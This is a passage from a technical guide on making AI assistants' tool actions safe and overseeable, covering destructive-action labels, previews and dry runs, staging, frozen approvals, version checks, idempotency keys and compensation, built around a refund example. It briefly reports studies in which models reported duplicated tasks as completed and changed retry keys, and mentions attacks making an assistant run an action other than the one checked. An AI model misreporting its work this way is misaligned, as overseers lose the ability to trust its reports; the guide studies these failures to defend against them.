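Some skills don't fit a single label. *SEP-1862* (Morrow, 2025), a proposal to change MCP, gives the example of `manage_files`, which can both read and delete files. Its label has to cover the worst case, so the developer must mark it as destructive. The user then gets a confirmation prompt even when the assistant would only read a file. People who see many unnecessary prompts may stop reading them, and Morrow adds that models may avoid a skill labeled destructive.

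The simplest solution is to split the skill. OpenAI recommends focused skills such as `list_projects`, `get_project` and `update_project` over one skill with many unrelated modes. If reading and deleting files are separate skills, each skill's label is true for every call, so the client doesn't have to inspect the inputs. But having more skills also gives the model more chances to choose the wrong one.

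A skill that runs any database command is harder to sort. The Model Context Protocol specification includes an example called `execute_sql`, which takes a query written in SQL, the standard language for databases. The same skill can count Hartwell's invoices or delete them, depending on the query. Checking that the query starts with SELECT, the SQL word for retrieving data, isn't enough, because a SELECT can call a stored function that changes records. It's safer to give the reporting skill a database account that can't write, and to put changes in a separate skill that uses an account that can write and has to wait before running.

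Morrow's proposal would instead let the client ask about each call in advance. The client would send the server the skill's name and the intended inputs through a new method, `tools/resolve`, and the server would return labels for that call. For `manage_files` with the action "read", the server would return read-only and non-destructive. If the server didn't support the method, the client would use the ordinary worst-case labels. The client would still need to trust the server, and would have to make the call with the same inputs it had asked about.

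This method isn't part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Morrow opened the proposal in November 2025, and it gained a sponsor and draft status in early 2026. In its April charter, the MCP interest group on annotations still listed the proposal as a draft and left open the broader question of labels that vary between calls. The July specification doesn't include the method, and the proposal wasn't on MCP's list of accepted and final proposals in late November.

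The July release does include a different way to treat calls individually. According to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, a server can reply to a call with a request for user input, such as a confirmation, and the client then resends the call with the answer attached. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, gives the example of a query that would delete data. The server can check the SQL, run a harmless count immediately and ask the user about a deletion. This works only if the server recognises the deletion, so a query that hides a change inside a stored function could still run without confirmation.

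### Checking that a read-only skill only reads

A developer can test a read-only label by running the skill many times and looking for changes. The test needs a copy of the system with realistic data. The developer records the state of everything the skill might affect, including database records, mailboxes, permissions and remaining quotas, before and after the runs. OpenAI advises developers to call every skill with both representative and invalid inputs. Invalid inputs help because error-handling code sometimes writes things that the normal code doesn't.

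Some differences will be unrelated to the skill, since scheduled jobs and clocks also change records. To identify these, the developer can run the copy for the same length of time without making any calls and see what changes. Some effects come late, such as an email that waits in a queue for an hour, so the developer shouldn't make the second recording immediately. To catch effects outside the copy, the developer can replace outside services with stand-ins that record every request they receive.

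If even one unexpected change traces back to the skill, and it matters to someone, the label is wrong. If nothing changes, the result depends on the number of calls. Suppose each call has a probability p of changing something. The probability that n independent calls change nothing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean test:

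(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, if a skill runs 300 times without changing anything, the upper limit on the true rate of calls that change something is about 3/300, or 1%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate were exactly 1%, 300 calls without a change would happen only about 4.9% of the time.

A limit of 1% isn't very reassuring for a busy skill. If staff search invoices 2,000 times a day, the skill could still make 20 unwanted changes a day. To lower the limit to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 clean calls. That is feasible in an automated test on a copy, but not on a service that charges for each query.

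The rule also assumes that the calls are independent, that they resemble real use and that the comparison catches every change. The first two assumptions often fail for software. If a search skill repairs a customer's record whenever the postcode is missing, 300 searches for customers with postcodes will never trigger the repair. Repeating one search 300 times may tell you little more than running it once. If the comparison catches only half of the changes, the limit doubles to 2%.

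Running the skill with read-only credentials avoids most of these problems. If the invoice search tries to repair a record, the database rejects the change and returns an error, even if the developer didn't think to test for a missing postcode. The developer can keep these credentials after the test, so the protection continues when staff start using the skill.

The developer still has to check what the credentials cover. In some databases a stored function runs with its owner's permissions, so an account that can't write directly may be able to write through the function. The skill may also hold a password for another system. A credit bureau may well class ordering a credit check as a read, so read-only credentials would still let the skill add a check to the applicant's file.

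## Producing a preview that matches what will happen

Labels determine which calls have to wait. A clerk deciding on a waiting refund needs an accurate preview of what it would do, and the preview's accuracy depends on how the software produces it. The table lists five methods, from least to most accurate, and shows whether each would reveal the four mistakes from the refund example.

| Method | Main cost | Wrong skill | Wrong inputs | Wrong time | Unwanted action |
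|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model describes the action | A little extra generation | Sometimes | Sometimes | Rarely | Sometimes |
| The software displays the exact inputs | Code that makes them readable | Yes | If the reader can interpret them | No | Yes, one call at a time |
| Static checks | Writing rules, plus false alarms | Rarely | If they break a rule | Rarely | No |
| Dry run in the target system | That system has to support it | Yes | Usually | Often | Yes, one call at a time |
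| Staging | Separate storage, plus delay | Yes | Usually | If a check before release looks for it | Yes, next to the rest of the task |

### The model's description and the actual request

The simplest way to produce a preview is to instruct the model to write what it is about to do and then wait. This works with any skill, including skills in old systems that have no preview of their own. It can also expose a misunderstanding. If the clerk asked the model to issue a refund and it writes "I'll email Hartwell to say its refund is on the way", she can correct the model before it sends the email.

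The model generates the description and the request separately, and nothing ensures that they match. It can write "refund $2,460 to Hartwell Supplies" and then generate a request with Hartwell Medical's account number. Such a preview may be worse than none, because the clerk has seen the right name and has little reason to check further.

The software avoids this problem by printing the skill's name and every input directly from the request it is about to run. Many approval screens leave the inputs out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) compares a conventional screen of this type with three that show more.

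An account number is hard to check by itself, so the code should look up the account and show the holder's name beside the number. The name has to come from the bank's or the company's records, because a name supplied by the model may repeat the model's mistake.

Even a readable list of inputs leaves out the state of the accounts, such as the pending payment on invoice 2058.

### Static checks

A static check tests a request against fixed rules without running it. For a refund, the rules might require a positive amount, an existing account and a valid invoice number.

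*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) describes a tool that checks shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer, without running them. It checks whether the command's syntax is valid, whether the program is installed and whether the program's help text lists the options used. In a test of 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. Once it had read a program's help text, it typically took about 2.55 milliseconds per command.

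The syntax and program checks alone caught half of the invalid commands, with no false alarms. The false alarms all came from the option check, which flagged real options that the checker had failed to extract from the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command that fails the syntax or program check, but only showing a warning for a suspicious option.

The false alarms would matter more in practice than in the test, where 80% of the commands were invalid. Suppose an assistant generates 1,000 commands and only 50 are invalid. The checker would catch about 48 of those, but it would also flag 95 of the 950 valid commands, so two out of three alarms would be false. Althoubi made the test's invalid commands by altering valid ones and tried only 42 commands from a real model, all of them valid, so the detection rate for models' own mistakes could be quite different.

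A static check can't determine whether a valid command is harmful or whether the user wanted it, so the refund to Hartwell Medical would still pass.

Althoubi's second experiment, on edits to program code, suggests a way to catch more of these mistakes. Some edits identified their target by line number, such as "replace lines 40–52", and when the file had shifted by one line, 99.1% of them silently changed the wrong code. Edits that quoted the exact code to replace never silently changed the wrong code, because they failed with an error if the quotation didn't match.

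A refund skill could work the same way by requiring both an account number and a customer name. If the code takes "Hartwell Supplies" from the clerk's sentence and the model supplies Hartwell Medical's account number, the two won't match and the software can refuse the request.

### Dry runs in Kubernetes

A dry run sends the request to the real system, which processes it without making the final change. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, offers this for any request that creates, changes or deletes something.

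The caller adds `dryRun=All` to the usual request. The server checks the caller's permission, merges the change with the existing record, fills in default values and validates the result. It then returns the record it would have stored, without storing it. If the real request would have failed because the record already exists, the dry run fails with the same error.

Kubernetes' *KEP-576* (2018), the design document for this feature, distinguishes it from a command-line option also called "dry run". That option only displayed the input, which was the object the tool would send. Users now choose between `client`, which prints the object, and `server`, which runs the server's checks. A developer who connects an assistant to any system should find out which of these the system's "dry run" does.

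Companies can also attach extension hooks, which are outside programs that Kubernetes calls to check or alter a request. A hook may change something in the process. Kubernetes' built-in quota check, for example, updates the available quota as it processes a request. If it did this in a dry run, a few previews could use up the quota without creating anything.

According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, each hook must declare whether it has side effects. `None` means it never has any, and `NoneOnDryRun` means it suppresses them during a dry run. If a hook declares neither, Kubernetes doesn't call it, and the whole dry-run request fails.

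This can be inconvenient. In the forum post *ECK 1.4.1 dry run is not working*, a user couldn't preview changes to Elastic's search software because its hooks listed their side effects as "Unknown". But a refused preview is much better than a preview that changes something. IBM's design has no such safeguard. Kubernetes still relies on what hooks declare, so a hook with a false declaration could make changes during a dry run.

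A dry run also requires the same permission as the real change, so an assistant that can preview a deletion can perform it. Kubernetes treats `dryRun` with no value as an ordinary request with side effects, so leaving out `=All` would turn a preview into a deletion. The company's code should add `dryRun=All`, because the model might omit it.

Some values in a dry run will differ from the real ones, including creation times, randomly generated names and some network addresses. Similarly, a preview of a refund can't show the real payment reference, which doesn't exist until the bank pays.

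### Terraform's plan

Terraform, a tool from HashiCorp, sets up servers and other infrastructure from a written configuration. To produce a preview, it reads the current state of the systems it manages, compares that state with the configuration and proposes changes that would make the two match, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*. The user can then see, for example, that a small edit would replace an entire server.

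Terraform and its plugins, called providers, work out the plan. Unlike a Kubernetes server, the cloud service doesn't process a trial request, so it may set some values only when the change runs. Terraform's design document *resource instance change lifecycle* requires providers to mark these values as unknown instead of guessing them. A finance assistant could likewise print "payment reference: unknown until the bank pays", which is more useful than an invented number.

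Terraform also compares the plan with the result. HashiCorp requires every value after an update to match its planned value, unless the provider had marked it as unknown. If a value doesn't match, Terraform reports the error "Provider produced inconsistent result". The error appears after the change has happened, so it alerts the developer to an inaccurate preview but doesn't protect the user.

Making these plans takes time because the tool reads the current state first. Users can skip that step, but HashiCorp warns that the plan may then be incomplete or incorrect. Saved plan files contain passwords and other sensitive data in plain text, even if they are hidden on screen, and a saved plan can become outdated when someone else changes the system.

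### The refund, before and after

A before-and-after preview also works well for the Hartwell refunds. Suppose the second $620 payment is still pending and the accounting system supports dry runs. The assistant requests both refunds in a dry run, and the preview lists each record that would change, plus the pending payment.

| Record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice 2041, for $1,840: cleared payments minus refunds | $3,680 | $1,840 |
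| Invoice 2058, for $620: cleared payments minus refunds | $620 | $0 |
| Invoice 2058: pending payment | $620 | $620 |
| The company's bank balance | $48,300 | $45,840 |
| Money sent to Hartwell Supplies, account ending 4471 | $0 | $2,460 |
| Payment references | None | Unknown until the bank pays |

In the first row, the company keeps one $1,840 payment and returns the other, as the clerk wanted. The second row shows the timing mistake. After the refund, no cleared payment would remain against a $620 invoice, so if the pending payment fails, Hartwell will not have paid that rent. The clerk can approve the larger refund and postpone the smaller one.

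If the model had used Hartwell Medical's account, the dry run might fail because the invoices belong to another tenant. If the accounting system doesn't check who owns the invoices, the preview would at least show Hartwell Medical's name beside the $2,460. If the model had chosen the email skill by mistake, the preview would show a new message and no change to any balance.

The preview doesn't show the unwanted apology email, because the model requests it only after the refunds. By then, the clerk has already approved them.

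If the bank doesn't offer a dry run, the code can still preview the accounting records and mark anything that depends on the bank as unknown.

### Staging the whole task

Staging prepares the actual change and holds it in a separate place. The preview of a staged email is the email itself, and releasing it sends exactly that text.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this to whole tasks. When an assistant edits or deletes files, the system makes the changes in a "shadow state", a separate version that only the current task can see. Later steps read the shadow version, so the assistant can continue as if the changes were real. Cordon holds messages and other outward actions in an outbox. When the task is ready, Cordon checks all of it together, then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox or discards everything.

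Cordon also records which earlier results each step used. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, an assistant investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key. It summarises the logs, writes a note and prepares a message for the team's chat. Each step seems reasonable, but the message may leak the secret outside the system. A check on the message alone could miss this if the summary no longer contains the exact key. Cordon has recorded that the message came from the logs, so it can stop the message from being sent.

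Chen and colleagues tested 45 workflows with risks such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the harmful effect went through in all 45. Cordon stopped all of them, while checks modelled on earlier defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected 5 only after the harm was done.

The comparison probably favours Cordon, because Chen and colleagues built both the workflows and the versions of the earlier defences. The risks they tested were also violations of security rules. A refund to the wrong Hartwell doesn't break a security rule, so Cordon's check could let it through unless someone wrote a rule for it or looked at the outbox.

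Staging had little effect on success at ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, which simulates conversations with customers, an assistant succeeded on 87.5% of tasks without Cordon and 90.0% with it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, it succeeded on all of them either way. In the 45 risky workflows, the average task took 25.6 seconds without Cordon and 31.4 seconds with it when every approval was granted.

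The main benefit for the finance assistant is that the clerk would see both refunds and the apology email in the outbox before anything went out. She could then release the refunds and delete the email.

Staging is less helpful for the refunds themselves. The bank hasn't received the held requests, so it hasn't checked the account or the balance. It also hasn't returned a payment reference, so the assistant can't put one in an email yet. It would make sense to combine the methods by doing a dry run of each item in the outbox, where the target system supports it.

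Cordon can stage only the actions that pass through it. If a plugin makes changes through its own connection, Cordon has to block those changes or record that they bypassed staging. Cordon also can't recall a message after releasing it.

### Predicting the result with a simulator or model

Some actions can't be dry-run or staged. A robot arm, for example, can't pick up a part without moving it. Intrinsic's *Preview*, a developer guide for robotics software, describes a function, `Skill.preview()`, that runs a skill in a simulated copy of the robot's surroundings. It returns the same type of result as the real skill without moving anything physical.

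The developer has to write this function separately for each skill, and it may become inaccurate if the real skill changes and nobody updates the preview. Some previews can't do anything useful. For example, a camera skill may only update the software's estimate of where objects are, but in a preview that estimate is identical to the simulated surroundings, so there is nothing to update. For the same reason, a preview can't show the arm missing a part that is slightly out of place.

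Researchers have also trained models to make such predictions. *Computer-Using World Model* (2026) describes a model for Microsoft Office that predicts how the screen would change after a click, first as text and then as an image. An assistant can use it to compare several clicks before making one, much as IBM's orchestrator compares agents. Using the model this way improved the assistant's decisions across a range of Office tasks.

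A language model can also simulate the target system's reply. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), simulated replies were initially judged more realistic than real ones in only 11.6% of comparisons. After the researchers gave the simulator past replies and read-only access to network services, the figure rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected if both were equally convincing. That is impressive for testing, but a realistic reply can still be wrong, and a convincing invented balance for Hartwell would mislead a clerk who needs the actual one.

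An action's effects are especially hard to predict when a system has automatic rules that the assistant can't see. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on ServiceNow, a system for managing IT requests and equipment, with more than 4,000 rules and 55 active workflows. In one example, assigning equipment to an employee triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's security clearance. The lower clearance then triggers another workflow, which removes some of the equipment. The assistant receives only a message that the assignment succeeded.

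Gupta and colleagues asked leading models from late 2025 to predict every database change that an action would cause. The models scored under 30% and almost never predicted the full set. The scoring was strict, and many errors came from giving a person's name where the database used an ID, which might not matter to a clerk. But the models also missed entire side effects. Newer models may do better, although without the rules, even a very capable model would have to guess.

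### A preview step in a working product

Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, describe a work-order management product whose skills follow a sequence with a preview in the middle. They sort the skills into three classes. Read skills have no side effects and can run speculatively. Write skills change things within the user's own area. Commit skills have effects that are irreversible or reach beyond that area, such as publishing material to every store.

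The full sequence has six steps:

1. Search for records that match a description, such as "downtown branch".
2. Resolve the matches to one record, or ask which one the user meant.
3. Preview the change and assess its risk, which helps decide whether a person must approve it.
4. Execute the change.
5. Verify the result by reading the record again and comparing it with the request.
6. Recover from any error, using the cause and suggested corrections that the skill returns.

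In one example, a user requests a ticket for a broken coffee machine at the "downtown branch". The preview shows which branch the software matched and that it would assign the ticket to Zhang Wei under a rule about shifts. The user never mentioned him, so a preview of only the user's inputs would have left him out.

The design lets skills skip the preview, and only 25 of the product's 85 skills support one. Of the 40 skills in the write and commit classes, at least 15 can therefore change something without a preview. Pan and Hou list ticket creation among the skills without a preview, which contradicts their own example.

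They compared the new design with conventional skills on 50 tasks, using the same language model for both.

| Measure | Conventional skills | New design |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 (64%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Errors from invented record IDs | 14 | 2 |
| Average time | 3.1 seconds | 4.6 seconds |

This improvement can't be attributed to the preview alone, because the new design also changed how the assistant searched for records, resolved IDs and received results. ID errors fell by 12 and completed tasks rose by 12, which suggests that better searching and ID matching may explain much of the gain, although one task could contain several errors. Testing the new design with only the preview removed would have shown how much the preview contributed.

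The paper's figures for speed also conflict. The new design took 1.5 seconds longer on average in the experiment, but in a later analysis it saves 1.3 seconds per task by avoiding failed attempts. Similarly, the amount of text the model processes rose by 680 tokens in the experiment but falls by 680 in the analysis. The experiment's measurements are probably the better guide, and an extra 1.5 seconds seems worthwhile if it prevents a wrong refund.

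### What no preview shows

Even a faithful preview of the Hartwell refunds would leave some things out:

- **Triggers in other systems.** The customer database might change Hartwell's credit limit when it detects a new refund. A dry run stores no refund, so the trigger never fires. One example record from Gupta and colleagues lists 88 field changes across four tables after a single update.
- **Recipients' reactions.** Hartwell's own accounts staff may have noticed the double payment and deducted $2,460 from next month's rent. The company would then have returned the money twice.
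- **Later events.** A colleague may issue the same refund by hand after the preview, or the bank's connection may fail between the two payments.
- **The clerk's intentions.** The preview can show that Hartwell Supplies would receive $2,460, but only the clerk knows whether she wanted to send it.

Developers can reduce the first problem by listing the systems that receive data from each skill and adding those systems' known rules to the preview. The preview should also state which systems it covers, so that the clerk doesn't assume nothing will change in the others.

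### Measuring how often preview and result differ

To measure accuracy, a developer can save each preview as a list of expected changes and compare it with what actually changed. Gupta and colleagues use a score for this that also works for previews. If P is the set of changes in the preview and A is the set of actual changes, then:

overlap = |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|

The overlap between the previewed and actual changes is the number that appear in both sets divided by the number that appear in either. Suppose a preview lists changes to two invoices and the bank balance. The refund makes those three changes, but also sends an automatic receipt to Hartwell and alters Hartwell's credit limit. The overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. A change counts as a match only if the record, the field, and the old and new values are all the same.

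The score gives every change equal weight, so missing an email to a customer counts the same as missing an internal timestamp. The developer should therefore also count the actions that had at least one unexpected change that mattered to someone. If 6 of 400 refunds had such a change, the rate is 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 3.2%. The developer should leave out values that the preview marked as unknown but count them separately, because a preview could otherwise avoid every error by marking everything as unknown.

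If the result differs from the preview, the preview may have been wrong, or the records may have changed before the action ran. To tell which, the software can produce a second preview just before the action runs. If the two previews differ, something probably changed in between. If they match but the result is different, the preview was more likely wrong.

The developer also has to allow time for delayed effects, such as a receipt sent overnight. Data from live use cover only the actions that people approved, which may be the simplest. Running a sample of rejected actions on a test copy would show whether previews are less accurate for unusual requests, where a clerk depends on them most.

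## Running exactly what was approved

A preview describes the records at one moment, but the action runs only after the clerk approves it, which may take minutes or hours. By then the model may have generated a different request, or a colleague may have changed the invoice. The software may also pay twice if a reply is lost.

### A procedure for closing the gap

The company's software can guard against these problems in five steps:

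1. Store the exact request when making the preview, including the account number that the software looked up, and run the stored copy after approval.
2. Record the version number of every record that the action would change or that the preview relied on.
3. Set an expiry time, after which the approval no longer counts.
4. Create a unique key for the action and send it with every attempt.
5. Just before running, compare the inputs, the versions and the time with the stored ones, and refuse if anything doesn't match. The clerk then gets a new preview.

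The code shouldn't have the model regenerate the request after approval, because the new text may contain a different amount or account. For this reason, Pan and Hou's product resumes from a stored snapshot of the approved call. The stored request also needs fixed values. If it were "refund everything we owe Hartwell", the clerk could approve $1,840 and the software could send $2,460 because the pending $620 payment cleared in the meantime.

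Version numbers deal with changes to the records. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes the underlying problem, in which an assistant reads something in one step and acts on it in a later step, assuming nothing has changed. According to the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the paper's combined defences of rewritten prompts, monitoring and merged skills reduced the share of runs with this flaw only from 12% to 8%. The survey also covers research showing that attackers can make an assistant execute a different action from the one it checked.

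It is safer for the accounting system to check the version than for the code to do it. The code sends an instruction such as "record this refund only if invoice 2041 is still at version 41", and the system compares the version and makes the change in a single operation, called a conditional write. If the code instead reads the version first and sends the change afterwards, a colleague can change the invoice in between.

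Checking too many records causes needless refusals. The company's bank balance changes with every payment, so requiring its version to be unchanged would block almost every refund. The software only needs to check that the balance still covers the refund.

The expiry guards against changes that don't appear in any record. Hartwell might phone at 10:15 to say it will deduct the overpayment from next month's rent, but the invoice would stay at version 41. A 30-minute limit wouldn't block an approval at 10:20, but it would block one the next morning.

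### The refund at 10:20

Suppose the clerk has postponed the smaller refund and wants to return only the $1,840.

- **10:00.** The assistant previews the refund against version 41 of invoice 2041. Hartwell has paid $3,680 against it, twice the amount due.
- **10:10.** A colleague issues the same refund by hand. The invoice moves to version 42, and $1,840 remains against it.
- **10:20.** The clerk, who still has the 10:00 preview on her screen, approves it.

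Without a version check, the software sends another $1,840. Hartwell has then received its full $3,680 back and paid no rent for that invoice. With the check, the accounting system finds version 42 where the request requires 41, so the software sends no money. A new preview shows the colleague's refund and that nothing is left to return.

Suppose the colleague did nothing, so the version check passes at 10:20. The bank pays, but its reply gets lost, so the code sends the request again. The request's key lets the bank recognise the repeat and return the original payment reference. Without the key, the bank would treat the repeat as a new refund and pay twice.

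| Protection | Total sent if the colleague had already paid | Total sent if the bank's reply was lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3,680 | $3,680 |
| Version check only | $1,840 | $3,680 |
| Key only | $3,680 | $1,840 |
| Both | $1,840 | $1,840 |

The version check doesn't prevent the second payment after a timeout because the accounting system hasn't recorded the first one yet. The colleague's refund didn't carry the same key, so the key doesn't prevent the clash with her.

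Using both still leaves a gap because the accounting system and the bank are separate. The colleague could start her refund after the version check but before the bank pays. The code can prevent this by using the conditional write to put a hold on the invoice before calling the bank. But if the colleague pays through the bank's website and forgets to record it, the invoice stays at version 41 and the duplicate refund goes through.

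### How models handle a missing reply

A capable model might handle a timeout sensibly without a key by checking whether the payment went through. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this on nine recent models with simulated services for billing, email and other work. Li instructed the models to perform each action exactly once. The software injected faults and recorded every action that took effect.

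| What went wrong | Runs with a duplicate, six strongest models |
|---|---|
| The service acted, but its reply got lost | 0.5% |
| The request was still on its way when the assistant stopped waiting | 56% |
| The network delivered the request twice | 74% |

The strongest models usually looked for the result before trying again, which works if the service has already acted. If the first request is still on its way, the search finds nothing, the model sends a second request, and both eventually take effect. When the network delivers a request twice, the model receives only a success message, so nothing prompts it to check. The rates cover only runs in which a fault occurred, so they don't show how often an assistant would make duplicates in ordinary use.

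Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem of late requests. Until a delayed request takes effect, the assistant sees exactly what it would see if the request had been lost. An assistant that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually send the request again. If the original was only delayed and arrives after the assistant resends it, the action happens twice.

Waiting helps only if the developer knows the longest possible delay. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking got 84% of runs right, and the average run took about 50 minutes. Software that attached keys got 94% right in 1.5 minutes.

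When Li changed the services so that every action that needed a key could accept one, duplicates fell from 28% to 4% across the faults tested. The rest came from models that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key on the retry, for instance by adding "-retry1". The company's code should therefore create and attach the key, as it does with the frozen inputs.

Developers build keys in different ways. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent, the type of action, the inputs and a block of time. A retry that falls into the next block would get a new key, and the bank could pay again. *UndoBench* (2026) calculates it from the task, the skill and the inputs, so the key stays the same if the program restarts. But two intended refunds of the same amount within one task would share a key, and the bank would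 ignore the second. A random key stored with each approval avoids both problems.

Services may also stop recognizing old keys. In Pan and Hou's product, a repeated key returns the earlier result for 24 hours by default, so a retry two days later would run the action again. Automatic retries should stop well before that limit.

If the bank doesn't accept keys, the code can check for the payment before retrying, but this doesn't solve the problem of late requests. It may be better to stop and ask a person. When Li's strongest models had no way to check, they usually asked a human operator, and so produced fewer duplicates (13%) than when they could search an up-to-date record (28%).

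### Naming the target so that a mistake fails

Freezing the inputs doesn't help if an input points to something that can move. Althoubi measured this with 640 edits to 224 Python files. He defined the correct result of each edit in advance, wrote the edit in several formats, and then changed the code around the target, for example by adding a line above it.

As described earlier, when code shifted by one line, almost all the edits that used line numbers silently changed the wrong code. Edits that quoted the code exactly failed with an error if the quotation no longer matched. Edits that named a function changed the wrong one 12.7% of the time even in unaltered files, because some files contained two functions with the same name.

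Approximate matching fell in between. It silently changed the wrong code in 2.3% of single edits and 39% of two-part edits, where each quotation was shorter. A stricter version, which refused short quotations and cases where two matches were almost equally good, made one silent mistake in 8,320 trials. But it applied only 51% of the single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for the looser version.

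The same applies to business records. "The third invoice in the list" works like a line number, because it points to a different invoice as soon as someone adds one above it. "Hartwell" works like a function name, because two tenants share it. Invoice number 2041 with the customer's full name and the amount works like a quotation, because all three must match the record. Refusals are acceptable here because the clerk only has to look at a new preview, whereas a wrong payment means asking another tenant for the money.

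Naming the target precisely can also make a retry harmless. Refunds in Li's simulated billing service are idempotent without a key. A real payment service could achieve this by requiring each refund request to specify the payment being returned and rejecting a second refund of the same payment. The version check would still be necessary because Hartwell paid invoice 2041 twice, so the colleague could return one payment and the assistant the other.

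### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European law already ties a payer's approval to a specific amount and payee. Article 5 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* requires this "dynamic linking" for remote electronic payments. When a customer approves a payment, the bank or other provider must tell the customer the amount and the payee. The provider's system generates an authentication code specific to both, and any change to either invalidates the code. Under Article 4, the provider may accept each code only once.

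The regulation doesn't prescribe a method. For example, the European Banking Authority (EBA) explains in a published answer that the code doesn't have to come from the payer's own device.

Dynamic linking is a legal version of freezing the inputs, but it covers only the amount and the payee. It would not have stopped the duplicate refund at 10:20, because both were the same as at 10:00. For a batch of payments, the code has to match only the total and the list of payees, so a company that wants to freeze the amount for each payee has to add that check to its own software.

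Providers may skip this authentication for some payments of up to €30 and for payments to payees on a list the customer has approved. They may also skip it for companies that use dedicated payment systems, if the authorities are satisfied that those systems are as secure. A finance assistant may well use such a system, and the company's own gate would then have to tie the approval to the payment.

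According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, the EU has no special rules for payments that an AI agent initiates, so the existing rules apply. The firm expects disputes over whether the user authorised the specific payee, amount and timing, which is a practical reason to keep the frozen request and the preview.

A replacement law, the Payment Services Regulation, is close to adoption. The agreed text from the Council of the EU keeps the requirement to link a remote payment "to a specific amount and a specific payee" and instructs the EBA to draft new technical standards. Berryman (2026) reports in *Two EU sites, two clocks* that the Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0. At the start of November, the law still needed a second reading in Parliament, signature and publication. Most of it will apply 21 months after it enters into force, so the 2018 rule will probably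 govern these payments until at least the second half of 2028.

### Checking the result

After the refund runs, the software should reread the invoice and the bank record and compare them with the approved preview. Pan and Hou's sequence includes this step, but only 13 of the product's 85 skills support it.

An error message doesn't prove that nothing happened, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. The software therefore needs a third result besides "done" and "not done", which it should show the clerk as "unknown, checking with the bank". It should write this message from the records, because the model's account is unreliable. In 90% of Li's runs with a duplicate, the model reported the task as completed.

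The records an assistant checks before retrying an action must be current. After a lost reply, models that checked first still duplicated the action in 13.4% of runs if the records lagged, compared with 0.8% if they were up to date. For example, a "sent mail" search that takes two minutes to update can't confirm an email sent ten seconds ago.

If the result is wrong, the software may be able to offset it with a compensating action, such as emailing a correction or asking Hartwell to return the money. This doesn't erase the original action. *UndoBench* excludes recovery methods that save and restore a copy of the system, partly because an assistant can't restore a payment service to its earlier state.

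A compensating action is also a new action, with its own permissions and its own ways to fail. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for the software that runs assistants, requires separate authorisation for it. The clerk's approval of a refund to Hartwell doesn't cover a letter asking for the money back.

### When a plan stops after step three

Suppose the clerk approves a five-step plan, and the bank rejects the payment in step four because Hartwell has closed the account.

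| Step | Result | Compensating action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Put a hold on invoice 2041 | Done | Remove the hold |
| 2. Create a credit note for $1,840 | Done | Cancel the credit note |
| 3. Add the credit note to Hartwell's statement | Done | Remove it from the statement |
| 4. Send $1,840 to Hartwell | Rejected | None needed |
| 5. Email Hartwell the payment reference | Not started | None needed |

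If the software stops here, Hartwell's statement shows a refund that never arrived, and the hold prevents anyone else from paying it. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) proposes treating the whole task as one unit, which counts as complete only if the required conditions are met. Otherwise the software reverses the steps that ran or compensates for them.

The software should work backwards from step three to step one. The statement refers to the credit note, so it has to change first. The hold comes off last so that nobody issues a refund while the records are inconsistent. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes an earlier system, SagaLLM, that also runs compensating actions in reverse order. SagaLLM has a language model choose each action and its inputs, which the paper criticises because the model can invent them. The developer can avoid this by writing the compensating action for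 each skill in advance.

The order of the steps also matters. All three completed steps are internal, so staff can reverse them without Hartwell's help. If the payment had been step two and the credit note had then failed, the company would have had to ask Hartwell to return the money or correct its records to account for a payment it had already sent. It's usually best to start with steps that staff can reverse and leave payments and messages until last.

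A timeout in step four needs more care than a rejection. If the code starts compensating immediately, it may cancel the credit note for a refund that Hartwell has already received. It should first retry with the same key, or check with the bank whether the money moved. If the payment succeeds but the email in step five fails, the code should leave the refund alone and retry the email, because the clerk wanted Hartwell to have the money.

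## Deciding which actions wait for a person

Frozen requests and version checks protect an action that someone has approved, but they don't determine which actions need approval. If every tag, note and reminder waited for the clerk, she would spend much of her day clicking "approve". The company has five choices for each kind of action.

| Treatment | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run freely | The software makes the call at once | Search Hartwell's invoices |
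| Run and offer undo | The software makes the change, reports it and shows a button that reverses it | Tag an invoice |
| Preview and confirm | The user approves the exact request first | Refund $400 |
| Require a second person | The user confirms, then a manager decides | Refund $40,000 |
| Forbid | The software refuses, whoever asks | Pay an account that isn't in the company's records |

An undo button helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) suggests a short countdown before a reversible action runs, so the user can cancel it without needing to approve anything.

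A second person who reviews an action has a different job from the user. Workato's *User confirmation*, a guide for companies that build assistants on Workato's automation platform, has the user check the inputs and a manager or application owner decide whether the request should go ahead. For example, a manager can judge whether the company should refund $40,000, but the clerk using the assistant is more likely to know which customer named Hartwell should receive it.

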